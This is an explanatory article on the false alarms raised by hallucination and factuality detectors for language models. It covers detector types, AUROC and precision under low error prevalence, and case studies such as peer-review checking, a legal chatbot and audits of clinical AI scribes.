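# The cost of false alarms in deployed hallucination and factuality detectors

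## What hallucination detectors do and how their errors are counted

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes write fluent statements that are false or that lack support in the source they should be based on. Researchers call both kinds of statement hallucinations. For example, a model may cite a court case that never took place, or add a detail to a summary that the original document does not contain.

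A hallucination detector scores text for these failures and flags the suspect parts. Companies attach detectors to their own chatbots, and similar tools check documents that people submit, such as legal briefs full of citations. Detectors also flag some correct statements. Each of these false alarms causes some harm, and how much depends on what the flag triggers. It is hard to find out how many false alarms to expect, because the figure that research papers usually report is not enough to calculate it.

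### Truth and groundedness

A statement can be true without being grounded (supported by the source). Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, give the example of a news article that mentioned only "Mr Juncker". A model's summary called him "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker". The office and first name were correct, but neither appeared in the article. A detector that compares the summary with the article should flag both details, but the same flags would be false alarms from a detector that checks facts against the world.

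Such cases are common. Cao and colleagues hand-labelled 2,838 names, dates and similar items in 800 summaries from the same model, and found that 441 were unsupported but true and 421 were unsupported and false. That model is long obsolete, but newer systems behave similarly. In *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026) tested three commercial products that use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program first fetches relevant documents and the model then answers from them. The researchers work for one of the three vendors. They asked each product 18 questions that the documents did not answer, and asked each question three times. The products answered anyway 74 times. A perfect groundedness detector would have flagged all 74 answers, including the 45 that were correct.

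When the source is wrong, a groundedness check can pass a sentence that repeats the error and flag one that is correct. Bouke (2026) points out the first problem in *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content*. The second follows from the definition in *FaithBench* (2024), a benchmark for summaries, under which "water is odorless" is a hallucination if the passage states that water smells. Before counting false alarms, an evaluator therefore has to decide whether the detector is supposed to test truth or groundedness.

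### The main families of detector

Some detectors need only the model that wrote the answer. They ask it the same question several times and measure how much the answers disagree. SelfCheckGPT, one such method, scores a sentence higher the more the other samples contradict it. Semantic entropy, another, compares the meanings of whole answers. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sampled ten answers per question and grouped those that imply each other, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one meaning. The score is the entropy of the groups, −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is the share of probability in each group. With ten samples of equal weight and natural logarithms, the score is 0 if all ten mean the same, about 0.69 if they split five and five, and about 2.3 if no two agree.

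The method flags answers that change from one sample to the next. When asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes answered KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D. But correct answers can vary too. When Farquhar and colleagues asked a model for the launch date of BSkyB's digital service, some samples said "1 October 1998" and one said only "1998". The grouping step separated them, so the method flagged a correct answer. Repeated sampling also misses errors that a model makes consistently. Lawal, Oli and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy*, describe a model that answered "Colon" in eight of ten samples for an image of the cecum, the pouch where the large bowel begins. SelfCheckGPT gave this answer 0.105 on a scale from 0 to 1, where a low score means little sign of hallucination. Semantic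 entropy also takes roughly ten times as much computing as a plain answer, according to *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), a blog post from OATML, the Oxford group behind the method.

Entailment classifiers take a source and a claim and return a probability that the source supports the claim. They are usually small models trained on labelled pairs. *GSAR* (2026), a paper on checking the work of several cooperating models, describes one example, Vectara's HHEM, as a fine-tuned classifier with a binary output, hallucinated or not. These classifiers test only groundedness, and they need a source to check against.

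An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model prompted to assess whether another text is correct or supported. It can receive the answer alone or with a source or reference answer, and it returns a verdict, a grade or a probability. RAGAS, an evaluation toolkit, splits an answer into single statements, has a judge check each one and reports the share that the retrieved documents support. Bouke prompted a mid-sized model to judge each sentence and used its probability of support as the score. On RAGTruth, a benchmark with human labels, this judge separated supported from unsupported sentences better than any other method in the comparison, but used about 28 times as much compute as MiniCheck, the small trained fact-checker that came second. Cherif (2026) warns in *HalluScan* that a judge can also hallucinate.

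Another approach uses the model's hidden states, the long lists of numbers it computes for each token (a word or piece of a word) as it generates text. A probe is a small classifier that takes a token's hidden state and returns the probability that the token belongs to a hallucination. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to find fabricated names, dates and citations, and scored each item by its highest-scoring token. Probes add almost no computation and produce scores while the model is still writing its answer. They need access to the model's internals, which companies that sell their models only as an online service do not give. For those models, an open model can process the text and supply its own hidden states.

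Look-ups check claims against sources outside the model. The program extracts claims from the text, searches a database or the web for evidence on each, and returns a verdict such as "supported" or "not supported". Checking a citation can be as simple as searching for its title in a catalogue. Checking long prose is slow, since one sentence may contain tens of claims and each may need several searches. Look-ups also raise false alarms. Obeso and colleagues used a model with web search to label their training data, and tested the model on Wikipedia passages into which they had inserted errors. The model found 729 of the 904 errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the items they had left unchanged.

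### What can follow a flag

The bluntest response is to block the answer. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells a check that can do this. According to AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*, the check takes a reference source, the user's query and the model's response. AWS replaces any response that scores below the customer's chosen threshold with a set message. A high score means good support, so a higher threshold blocks more responses. If the customer chooses the action NONE, AWS only records the result. Blocking can also happen mid-answer. Obeso and colleagues stopped a model as soon as any token's score passed the threshold and replaced the answer with an admission of ignorance. When the alarm is false, the user loses a correct answer and may never learn that there was one. In Obeso and colleagues' experiments, reducing hallucinations meaningfully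 meant losing roughly half of the correct answers.

Rewriting a flagged answer does less damage than withholding it. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) compares three repairs: deleting the unsupported claim, replacing it with text from the source, and having a model rewrite it. After a false alarm, the user still gets an answer, but the repair deletes or changes a correct sentence, and a bad rewrite can introduce an error.

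A visible warning leaves the answer unchanged, but a false alarm makes the reader doubt something true or spend minutes checking it. After enough false alarms, the reader may give the next warning less attention.

A flag can also send the item to a reviewer's queue. Bouke recommends this over a silent filter, which can suppress correct statements. When the flag is a false alarm, the reviewer still has to open the source, compare the passages and clear the flag. If the text is somebody's own brief or article, a flag can amount to an accusation, and the author has to prove that the reference is real.

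A false alarm probably wastes the least time and computing if the system responds to it by searching for more evidence before it answers, an option that Farquhar and colleagues mention. The unneeded search takes a few seconds and some computing.

### Four outcomes and three rates

Most detectors give each statement a score and flag those that score above a threshold the operator chooses. Each statement then falls into one of four groups, depending on whether it is false and whether the detector flags it. The table uses invented numbers for a batch of 1,000 statements, 100 false and 900 true, at two thresholds.

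| | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False statements flagged (catches) | 80 | 60 |
| False statements not flagged (misses) | 20 | 40 |
| True statements flagged (false alarms) | 90 | 18 |
| True statements not flagged (correct passes) | 810 | 882 |
| Recall | 80% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 2% |
| Precision | 47% | 77% |

Recall is the share of real errors that the detector flags, 80 of 100 at the lower threshold. The false positive rate is the share of correct statements that the detector flags, 90 of 900. Precision is the share of flags that are real errors, 80 of 170. Medical researchers call precision the positive predictive value.

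People easily confuse the false positive rate with the share of flags that are wrong. A false positive rate of 10% sounds as if one flag in ten were mistaken. At the lower threshold more than half of them are, because there are nine true statements for every false one. (With fewer real errors in the batch, precision would be lower still.)

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 removes 72 false alarms but also loses 20 correct detections. Each column shows an operating point, which is the detector's recall and false positive rate at that threshold. The detector is the same in both columns, and which operating point is better depends on how much harm a miss and a false alarm each cause.

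The false alarm rate depends on whether sentences or whole answers are counted. Suppose the 2% applies to single sentences, and a chatbot writes a 20-sentence answer with no errors. If false alarms are independent, the chance that at least one sentence is flagged is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. A vendor could truthfully advertise a 2% rate even if about a third of error-free answers of this length carried a warning.

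All of these counts also depend on labels that mark which statements are false, and in large tests another program often assigns those labels. When Obeso and colleagues had a person label 50 items independently, the person and the program agreed on 84% of them. Bad labels can invalidate a test. In *Does the Ranking Hold?*, Mittal and Mittal (2026) used a standard word-matching labeller on one set of questions. It marked about 60% of two small models' answers as correct, although published accuracy for models of that size is below 30%. Measured against those labels, all four detectors in the test looked close to useless. The same four did well on another question set with a different labeller.

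### What AUROC does not tell a buyer

Researchers usually summarize a detector's performance with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (some papers write AUC). The curve plots recall against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen hallucination scores higher than a randomly chosen correct statement, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. The LLM judge in Bouke's comparison reached 0.853 on RAGTruth, so it scored an unsupported sentence as more suspect than a supported one in about 85 of every 100 pairs.

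*Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) gives two reasons to use AUROC, that it is robust when one class greatly outnumbers the other and that it does not depend on a threshold. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) also use it as their primary measure in *OpenHalDet*, a benchmark of 16 detectors on 17 datasets. AUROC makes sense for comparing methods in a laboratory. But a buyer has to run the detector at one threshold, on text with a particular share of errors, and the number of false alarms depends on both.

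Obeso and colleagues report that two simple detectors had practically the same AUROC, 0.71, on long answers from one large model. But with each threshold set to flag 10% of correct items, one detector found 30% of the hallucinated items and the other found 39%. AUROC also covers thresholds at which a detector flags half or more of all correct statements, and an advantage there doesn't help someone who can tolerate only 10%. Even the best probe in that test, with an AUROC of 0.90, found only 72% of the hallucinated items at the 10% setting.

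When hallucinations are rare, a detector with a high AUROC can still raise more false alarms than correct ones. In *External Observers May See More Clearly*, Gupta and Buscaldi (2026) trained probes to mark the exact token where a hallucination begins. Only 265 of the 10,985 tokens in the test set (2.4%) were such starting points. The simplest probe had an AUROC of 0.90 and found 39% of them with a precision of 0.32, which works out at roughly 103 correct flags and 220 wrong ones, even though it wrongly flagged only about 2% of the other tokens. Gupta and Buscaldi warn that AUROC "can be overly optimistic under imbalance". The task is unusually strict, since a flag that comes one token late counts as wrong, and the experiment used small models and a single training run.

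A published AUROC may not hold on the buyer's text. The AUROC of Bouke's judge dropped from 0.853 to 0.714 on a benchmark of short answers. Li and colleagues found that how well detectors work depends on the task and on the model that wrote the text. Mittal and Mittal tested four detectors, and semantic entropy ranked last on one small model and first on another. Each model gave only 5 to 12 correct answers, so the order could be luck.

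Some papers report figures closer to what a buyer needs. Obeso and colleagues give recall at a false positive rate of 10%, while *D²HScore* (2025) defines the false positive rate at the threshold where recall reaches 95%. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) adds the area under the precision-recall curve, which is more informative when hallucinations are the minority. However, that area still summarizes performance over all thresholds, and it changes with the share of errors in the test set. To learn how many false alarms to expect, a buyer has to fix a threshold, run the detector on a sample of the text it will process, and have people check the flags.

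## Why most flags are false when errors are rare

A detector's false alarms come from correct statements, which far outnumber wrong ones in most text. Even a modest false positive rate can therefore produce more false alarms than there are errors.

### From recall and false positive rate to precision

Bayes' rule gives a detector's precision from its recall *r*, its false positive rate *f* and the prevalence *p*, which is the share of all checked statements that are wrong.

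A randomly chosen statement is wrong with probability *p*, and the detector flags a wrong statement with probability *r*, so real catches make up a share *rp* of all statements. The statement is correct with probability 1 − *p*, and the detector flags a correct one with probability *f*, so false alarms make up *f*(1 − *p*). Precision is the catches divided by all the flags:

precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

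The table applies this to a detector with 90% recall and a 10% false positive rate, run on two batches of 1,000 statements.

| | 2% of statements wrong | 20% of statements wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong statements | 20 | 200 |
| Correct statements | 980 | 800 |
| Real catches | 18 | 180 |
| False alarms | 98 | 80 |
| Precision | 16% | 69% |

Real detectors can have rates like these. In *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026), a study of numerical hallucinations in finance models, an automatic detector of overt hallucinations had 98.9% recall and a 13.0% false positive rate on a small human-labeled set. At 2% prevalence, about 13% of its flags would be correct.

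The ratio of catches to false alarms is easier to work out, because it equals *r*/*f* times the ratio of wrong to correct statements. When 2% of statements are wrong, there is one wrong statement for every 49 correct ones. Since *r*/*f* is 9 here, the detector makes 9 catches for every 49 false alarms. Half of its flags are right when 10% of statements are wrong, and most are false at lower error rates.

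When errors are rare, better recall barely improves precision. At 2% prevalence, perfect recall would raise precision from 16% to 17%, while cutting the false positive rate from 10% to 1% would raise it to 65%. The same arithmetic applies to software that proofreads radiology reports and to citation checkers. *HALLMARK* (2026) estimates that if 2% of references are hallucinated, 4% of the citations GPT-5.1 flags would actually be hallucinated.

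### Twenty errors in 1,161 peer reviews

*HalluPeer* (Lin, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on text in which errors are rare. Two experts compared each of 1,161 reviews from NeurIPS 2024, a machine-learning conference, with the paper it reviewed. They found 20 reviews (1.7%) with a claim that the paper contradicted or did not support. The experts did not see any detector's output, so the count includes errors that a detector might miss.

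The researchers fine-tuned an open model, Qwen3-32B, on reviews with artificially inserted errors. It caught all 20 real errors but flagged 272 reviews in total, so its precision was 20/272, or 7.4%. Claude Opus 4.7, a general-purpose model from Anthropic which they prompted but did not fine-tune, caught 85% of the errors at a false positive rate of 0.3%. This works out to 17 errors caught and 3 false alarms, a precision of 85%.

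Twenty errors are too few to tell whether the fine-tuned model or Opus has higher recall. The exact 95% confidence interval for recall is 83% to 100% for the fine-tuned model and 62% to 97% for Opus. The difference in false alarms, 252 against 3, is far too large to be due to chance.

Whether 7.4% precision is good enough depends on how the flags are used. Without a detector, a person would have to read about 58 reviews to find one error. If they read only the reviews flagged by the fine-tuned model, they would have to read about 14. Lin and colleagues suggest using the model as a first screen, with a person or a stronger model judging the 272 candidates. If each flag went straight to the reviewer as a complaint, 252 of the 272 complaints would be unfounded.

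A separate check gave a similar figure. The team ran its fine-tuned detector on 13,803 NeurIPS reviews and inspected 200 consecutive flags. Only 11 (5.5%) were real errors.

On the artificial test data, where about half of the reviews contained an inserted error, a fine-tuned Qwen3-32B had a precision of 87% and a recall of 85%. The published figures imply a false positive rate of about 13%. At a prevalence of 1.7%, the same recall and false positive rate would give a precision of only about 10%. So the lower prevalence explains most of the drop in precision from 87% to 7%, and a higher false positive rate on real reviews explains the rest.

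### Precision measured in one place does not hold in another

Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, used a detector from finance to measure how badly a precision figure can transfer from one setting to another. The detector looked for scheduled US economic announcements in the prices of S&P 500 futures, which are contracts on an index of large American companies. It flagged a time window if the price moved sharply within two minutes. The researchers could check every flag against official calendars of the announcements.

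They compared three pools of candidate dates:

| Candidate dates | Share with a real announcement | Flags | Real | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Federal Reserve meeting calendar | 100% | 126 | 126 | 100% |
| First Friday of each month (jobs figures) | 82% | 122 | 111 | 91% |
| Business days 6 to 16 of each month (inflation figures) | 10.5% | 596 | 109 | 18% |

Precision in the third pool was 0.183, so the average from the two high-prevalence pools, 0.955, would have been a poor estimate. Bayes' rule gave 0.177 using the third pool's own recall, which nobody would know in advance. With the recall from either of the other pools, it still gives a value between 0.18 and 0.23.

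The detector had a bug. It compared two-minute price moves with the typical size of one-second moves without adjusting for the longer interval, so it would flag about 36% of windows with only ordinary price movement. Tests on the Federal Reserve's calendar could not have exposed this, because every date had a real announcement and no flag could be false. Huang and colleagues point out that a test at very high prevalence provides almost no information about the false positive rate.

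The size of the error is specific to this faulty detector and these prices, but the same formula applies to hallucination detectors. Averages over mixed traffic can also mislead. The detector's precision was 41% across all three pools combined, but far from 41% in each pool. A company that runs one detector on both customer chats and legal research should expect a different precision in each.

### Why balanced benchmarks mislead buyers

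Benchmark designers have good reason to include many errors. If only 2% of answers are wrong, annotators have to label 5,000 answers to find 100 errors. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, list the share of hallucinated answers in four benchmarks: 50% in HaluEval, 44.5% in Dolly, 35% in their own TRIVIA+ and 29% in the question-answering part of RAGTruth. For TRIVIA+, they chose questions on which one model's answer shared few words with the reference answer, because they expected more hallucinations there.

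An LLM judge tested on four datasets had almost the same recall on HaluEval and RAGTruth, 0.87 and 0.86, but its precision was 0.78 on HaluEval and 0.48 on RAGTruth. Its precision was lower on RAGTruth because fewer of the answers were hallucinated. The judge's precision, recall and accuracy together imply that about 18% of the RAGTruth answers in the test were hallucinated, against half of the HaluEval ones. They also imply a false positive rate of about 20% on RAGTruth and about 24% on HaluEval. If the judge kept its RAGTruth recall and false positive rate but only 2% of answers were hallucinated, about 8% of its flags would be right.

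A detector that flags too much can look good on a benchmark full of errors. *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) compared detectors by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall. One detector was trained on data in which 96% of the examples contained hallucinations. It scored 0.556 on a set of answers in which about a third of the words were hallucinated, and 0.072 on a set where 4% were. In another of the paper's datasets, 91% of the responses contain hallucinations, so a program that flagged every response would have 91% precision and perfect recall.

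Recall and the false positive rate transfer better than precision, but they can also change. HaluEval's errors came from a model instructed to write wrong answers, and such errors are easier to spot than natural ones. A detector that Chen and colleagues fine-tuned on each benchmark had a recall of 0.993 on HaluEval and 0.700 on RAGTruth, whereas the judge's recall hardly differed between the two. Benchmarks also define hallucination differently, which is another reason Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, consider scores hard to compare across them. A buyer can at least ask for recall and the false positive rate at a stated threshold and combine them with its own prevalence in the formula.

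### Better models make the same flags less precise

Errors also become rarer when the model that writes the text improves. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart of results for the models in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), shows that 12.7% of claims were incorrect for the older model o3 and 4.5% for GPT-5 Thinking. The news site Aigazine reports 0.8% for a later model, GPT-5.2 Thinking, but that is from a different test, on which GPT-5 Thinking scored 1.1%, so it is not directly comparable with the first two figures.

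They do span a realistic range. Suppose a company keeps the detector with 90% recall and a 10% false positive rate while its chatbot improves:

| Share of claims wrong | Catches per 1,000 claims | False alarms per 1,000 claims | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12.7% | 114 | 87 | 57% |
| 4.5% | 41 | 96 | 30% |
| 0.8% | 7 | 99 | 7% |

The number of false alarms hardly changes, so reviewers would still have to clear nearly a hundred per thousand claims, but they would find far fewer errors.

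The table holds recall and the false positive rate constant. A better model's remaining errors may be subtler, which would lower recall and reduce precision further. If its correct claims are also easier to verify, however, the false positive rate could fall.

Prevalence is hard to measure reliably because most published rates come from automatic detectors. OpenAI used a language model with web access to find errors in ChatGPT's answers, and notes that such models can make mistakes. If a grader marks 0.8% of claims as wrong, its false positive rate on those claims can't be much above 0.8%, but false alarms could still account for a large part of the 0.8%. Some headline rates don't measure prevalence. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports a Google model's result on a benchmark of factual questions, not a share of all the claims the model makes.

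Counting flags can considerably overstate the number of errors. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) compares four versions of a system that answers questions from heart-disease guidelines. An automatic checker flagged 141 to 157 claims in each version, but an audit found that only 44.7% to 50.6% of the flagged claims were true hallucinations.

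An operator who knows the detector's rates can correct for this:

prevalence = (share flagged − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

In the example at the start of this section, the detector flagged 11.6% of the statements, so the corrected estimate is (0.116 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 2%, which is the true error rate. But when errors are rare, the estimate is very sensitive to the assumed false positive rate. If the operator assumed 11% instead of 10%, the estimate would drop to 0.8%.

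### How false alarms add up over an answer

Many detectors check an answer claim by claim and attach a warning if any claim fails. The chance of a false alarm therefore grows with the number of claims, as in the earlier example of a 20-sentence answer. At a false positive rate of 5% per claim, about 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰) of fully correct 20-claim answers get at least one flag if the detector's errors are independent. The share falls to 30% for answers with seven claims, which is close to the average of about six to eight correct claims in the ChatGPT responses in OpenAI's chart.

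*Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) says that standard evaluation metrics in general assume independence. This assumption is unlikely to hold exactly, because the claims in one answer usually share a topic and a source. A detector that misreads the source may wrongly flag several of them.

Correlation concentrates false alarms in fewer answers, but the average remains one per 20-claim answer. In the extreme case, the detector flags either all 20 claims or none, and only 5% of correct answers get a warning. For an intermediate case, suppose one answer in ten is on a topic the detector handles poorly, and it flags 41% of the true claims in those answers and 1% in all others. The average false-alarm rate is still 5%, but about 26% of fully correct answers get a flag, and those on the difficult topic get about eight each.

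The per-claim rate is therefore not enough to predict how many users will see a false warning. An operator can measure this number directly by running the detector on complete answers that people have found to be correct. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses the average length of unbroken runs of false alarms to check whether they cluster.

Real errors add up over an answer as well. OpenAI notes that error rates are far higher per response than per claim, because most responses contain many claims. If 2% of claims are wrong, independently of each other, 33% of 20-claim answers contain at least one error. A detector with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate per claim would then flag 75% of all answers, and 43% of the flagged answers would contain an error. That is higher than its 27% precision on single claims, but a warning on so many answers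 is of little use to a reader, since it only raises the chance of an error from 33% to 43%.

Statisticians call this the multiple testing problem. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms, but to flag only 5% of correct 20-claim answers, the detector would need a false positive rate of about 0.26% per claim, assuming its errors are independent. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026), which addresses the same problem in detecting unusual data points, warns that stricter tests also suppress genuine detections. It favours controlling the false discovery rate, the share of alarms that are false (one minus precision).

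False alarms also add up when several detectors score the same answer and any one of them can trigger a flag. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (2025) describes a way to combine the scores, which measures how unusual each score is compared with those of prompts that did not lead to hallucinations, then applies a series of thresholds to the ranked results. With enough such prompts, this very probably keeps the combined false positive rate below a chosen limit, even if the scores depend on each other. But most flags can still be false when errors are rare. If 2% of answers are wrong, a detector that catches every error and wrongly flags 5% of correct answers is right in only 29% of its flags.

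## Why detectors flag true statements, and how a second check helps

A false positive rate combines several kinds of mistake that have different remedies. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* reports an audit of heart-disease answers that sorted the checker's 606 flags by cause. Of these, 284 marked real errors. In another 235, the claim agreed with the guidelines and the checker had misjudged it. In 50, the claim was correct according to another source, and in 37 it followed a different edition of the guidelines. Misjudgement caused nearly three quarters of the false alarms, and the rest fell on claims that matched a document other than the one in the checker's database.

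### Rewording and inference

A literal checker mistakes a paraphrase for an error. In *Beyond Literal Summarization*, Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026) at Augnito, a vendor of clinical documentation software, ran an LLM judge on medical notes that a language model had written from 100 consultations. They told the judge to flag any claim that the conversation did not state directly. One patient said he felt some nausea but had not vomited, and the note recorded "Nausea without emesis". The judge flagged it because "emesis", the medical word for vomiting, did not occur in the transcript. It also flagged "Patient is on lisinopril" because the patient had called the drug by its brand name, Zestril.

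Detectors that compare overall meaning instead of words can also flag true statements. They turn the answer and the source into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and flag answers that are too far from the source. In *The Semantic Illusion* (2025), this approach raised no false alarms on a test set whose wrong answers belonged to other questions. On HaluEval, where a model had written the wrong answers, the false positive rate was 100%. A fluent wrong answer stays on topic and may change only a date, so it can be as close to the source as a correct paraphrase. Any threshold that flags the wrong answer then flags the paraphrase too.

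A language model can handle synonyms better, but the comparison is still hard. The cardiology checker had to decide from five short passages whether a recommendation concerned the same kind of patient and whether different units or wording meant the same thing. Some apparent contradictions arose only because the program had split the answer into single claims, which removed their context.

A detector may also flag a statement that the source implies but doesn't state. Vachhani and colleagues' judge flagged the diagnosis "GERD" (acid reflux disease) as invented because the doctor had never named it. But the patient had described a burning pain that rose into his chest and woke him at night, and the doctor had put him on a drug that reduces stomach acid. Clinicians are expected to infer the diagnosis from such evidence when they write a note.

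### Advice, questions and missing evidence

Some flagged text makes no factual claim at all. *HalluDetect* (Anaokar, Ganatra et al., 2025) studied a chatbot that helps Indian consumers with complaints against companies. LettuceDetect, a classifier that labels each token of an answer as supported or unsupported by the retrieved documents, flagged the chatbot's question "Do you have any evidence or documentation to support your claim?" Nothing in a legal database would support a question like this. Existing detectors also flagged common-sense remarks such as "the doctor should have given the correct medicines".

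To prevent a related mistake, the cardiology system labelled statements about the individual patient and exempted them from checking, since no guideline can confirm one person's blood pressure.

Other false alarms come from gaps in the evidence. Anaokar and colleagues' detector flagged an email address in a draft legal notice because the address was not in the legal documents, although the user had typed it earlier in the conversation. An error analysis in *LUMINA* (2025), a paper on detecting hallucinations in retrieval-augmented systems, traces many false positives to poor retrieved documents. A better classifier would not help much in such cases, because it would still lack the passage that supports the statement. A citation checker has the same problem when its catalogue lacks a real book.

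Detectors can also flag a true statement because their evidence predates the fact. Suppose an LLM judge with training data up to 2024 and no search tool has to assess the sentence "The European Society of Cardiology published a guideline on valvular heart disease in 2025". The sentence is true, but the judge has no record of the guideline and may call it invented. A search tool fixes this if its index is current. An outdated reference library can cause the same false alarm in a groundedness check.

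### Mistakes in the benchmark labels

Sometimes a detector correctly flags a hallucination that the benchmark's labels missed. A detector in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* flagged 916 of the 2,700 test responses in the RAGTruth benchmark. According to the benchmark's labels, 740 of these contained hallucinations and 176 were clean, which gives a precision of 81% and a false positive rate of 10%.

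But RAGTruth's annotators missed errors. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) describes a new annotation of the benchmark, which marks at least one hallucination in 676 responses that the original labels treat as clean. One newly marked error was the name "John Doe", which the model had probably supplied because it is a common placeholder. If 50 of the 176 supposed false alarms were real errors of this kind, the detector's precision would be 86%. (Its recall could still turn out lower than reported, since the new labels may also reveal errors it did not flag.)

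Annotators err in the other direction too. *LUMINA*'s error analysis found cases where they had labelled equivalent wording as a hallucination. A detector that correctly passes such a sentence is then scored as having missed a hallucination, and a developer who tunes it to remove these misses will make it flag paraphrases.

### A severity filter in a legal chatbot

Anaokar and colleagues built HalluDetect to remove false alarms on questions, courtesies and ordinary advice. It first retrieves twice as many documents as the chatbot used and has a model summarise the earlier conversation. The model then lists every statement in the new answer that seems wrong or unsupported, with a reason for each. Given a second prompt, the model scores each listed statement from 1 to 5 by how much harm it could do, and the program drops those that score below 4.

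In one conversation, a user asked about consumer courts in the Indian state of Tripura. The first pass listed the state commission's location, two phone numbers and the chatbot's closing offer of further help, because the retrieved documents mentioned none of them. The second pass scored the location 4, the phone numbers 5 and the offer 1, so only the offer was removed from the list.

For the evaluation, legal experts held 115 conversations with the chatbot, averaging about seven turns and four hallucinations each. Human reviewers then judged the flags of HalluDetect and two earlier detectors, LettuceDetect and version 2.1 of Vectara's HHEM. The last column of the table is calculated from the precision and recall, and is approximate because both are averages over conversations.

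| Detector | Precision | Recall | False alarms per 100 real errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HHEM 2.1 | 28% | 98% | about 250 |
| LettuceDetect | 31% | 97% | about 220 |
| HalluDetect with GPT-4o mini | 54% | 94% | about 80 |
| HalluDetect with Llama 3.1 | 55% | 81% | about 70 |

The choice of model had little effect on HalluDetect's precision but a large effect on how many real errors it missed. With GPT-4o mini, it raised roughly a third as many false alarms as LettuceDetect and caught about 3 fewer errors in every 100. With Llama 3.1, its precision was almost the same, but it caught 16 fewer.

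The comparison probably overstates HalluDetect's advantage. The annotators used it to help find the errors, so an error that only HalluDetect noticed was more likely to enter the answer key. The two older detectors also processed one turn at a time and had no summary of the conversation. The experiment compared complete systems, so it does not show how much of the gain came from the severity filter and how much from the extra documents. HalluDetect processes about 2.5 times as many tokens as the chatbot it checks.

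A severity score measures how much harm a statement could do if it were wrong, not whether it is true. The location in Tripura scored 4 because a wrong location could send the user to a body that does not exist. If the location was right, the flag was a false alarm, and the filter kept the flag because the statement was important. The filter is good at removing false alarms on pleasantries, but it removes few on true, consequential statements that the documents don't mention, which are the ones a user would most want to keep.

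### Who decides what counts as a false alarm

Even with a perfect reader and complete evidence, someone has to decide which departures from the source count as errors. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this decision matters. The study audited three commercial AI scribes, programs that draft a doctor's notes from a consultation, using 565 notes from 142 recorded, simulated or scripted consultations. A model searched the notes for possible errors, and a panel of models then tried to refute each finding.

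To isolate the effect of the panel's instructions, Fox and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 review 1,295 candidate errors from 115 of the notes twice, with different instructions but the same notes, transcripts and settings. In one review, the model had to refute a candidate if that was at all defensible, for example because the note merely paraphrased the transcript, made a justified clinical inference or contained an unimportant slip. These instructions ended with "Default to REFUTED if you are uncertain". In the other review, the model had to judge whether a reasonable reviewer would want the passage corrected before the note entered the record, even if the point was minor or arguable.

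The model upheld 121 candidates (9.3%) under the first instruction and 1,023 (79.0%) under the second. Every candidate it upheld under the first was also upheld under the second. So 91% of the same suspected errors were false alarms by the first standard, and 21% by the second. The share of notes with at least one confirmed error rose from 27.8% to 96.5%.

Changing the model had a smaller effect. GPT-5.5, told to refute the candidates, upheld 17.8% of them. A panel of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5, with a third model to break ties, upheld 10.3%, about the same as Claude Opus 5 alone.

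Much of the gap between the two instructions is about what is worth reporting rather than what is true. The starkest example is text under the wrong heading, where the panel upheld 4.3% of candidates and the more permissive review upheld 88.5%. A symptom in the wrong section is a defect in the note, but the sentence may still be accurate. Omissions raise a similar question. Fox and colleagues examined 40 rejected omissions and found that the panel had rejected 10 of them because the supposedly missing fact appeared elsewhere in the note. A doctor who looks only at the allergy section might still consider an allergy recorded elsewhere to be missing.

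Fox and colleagues compare their result with the study by Vachhani and colleagues, who changed the standard in the opposite direction. After the literal judge had flagged 35.2% of claims on average, Vachhani and colleagues told a second judge to accept paraphrases, standard summary phrases and reasonable medical inferences. The flagged rate fell to 9.1%, close to the 10.4% that human annotators found. This experiment isolates the effect of the standard less well than the scribe audit, because the second judge also received a medical knowledge base and could look for support in every section of the facts. Some of the reduction must come from better evidence, such as an entry that equates Zestril with lisinopril. The judge and the annotators may also have flagged different claims, even though their average rates were similar.

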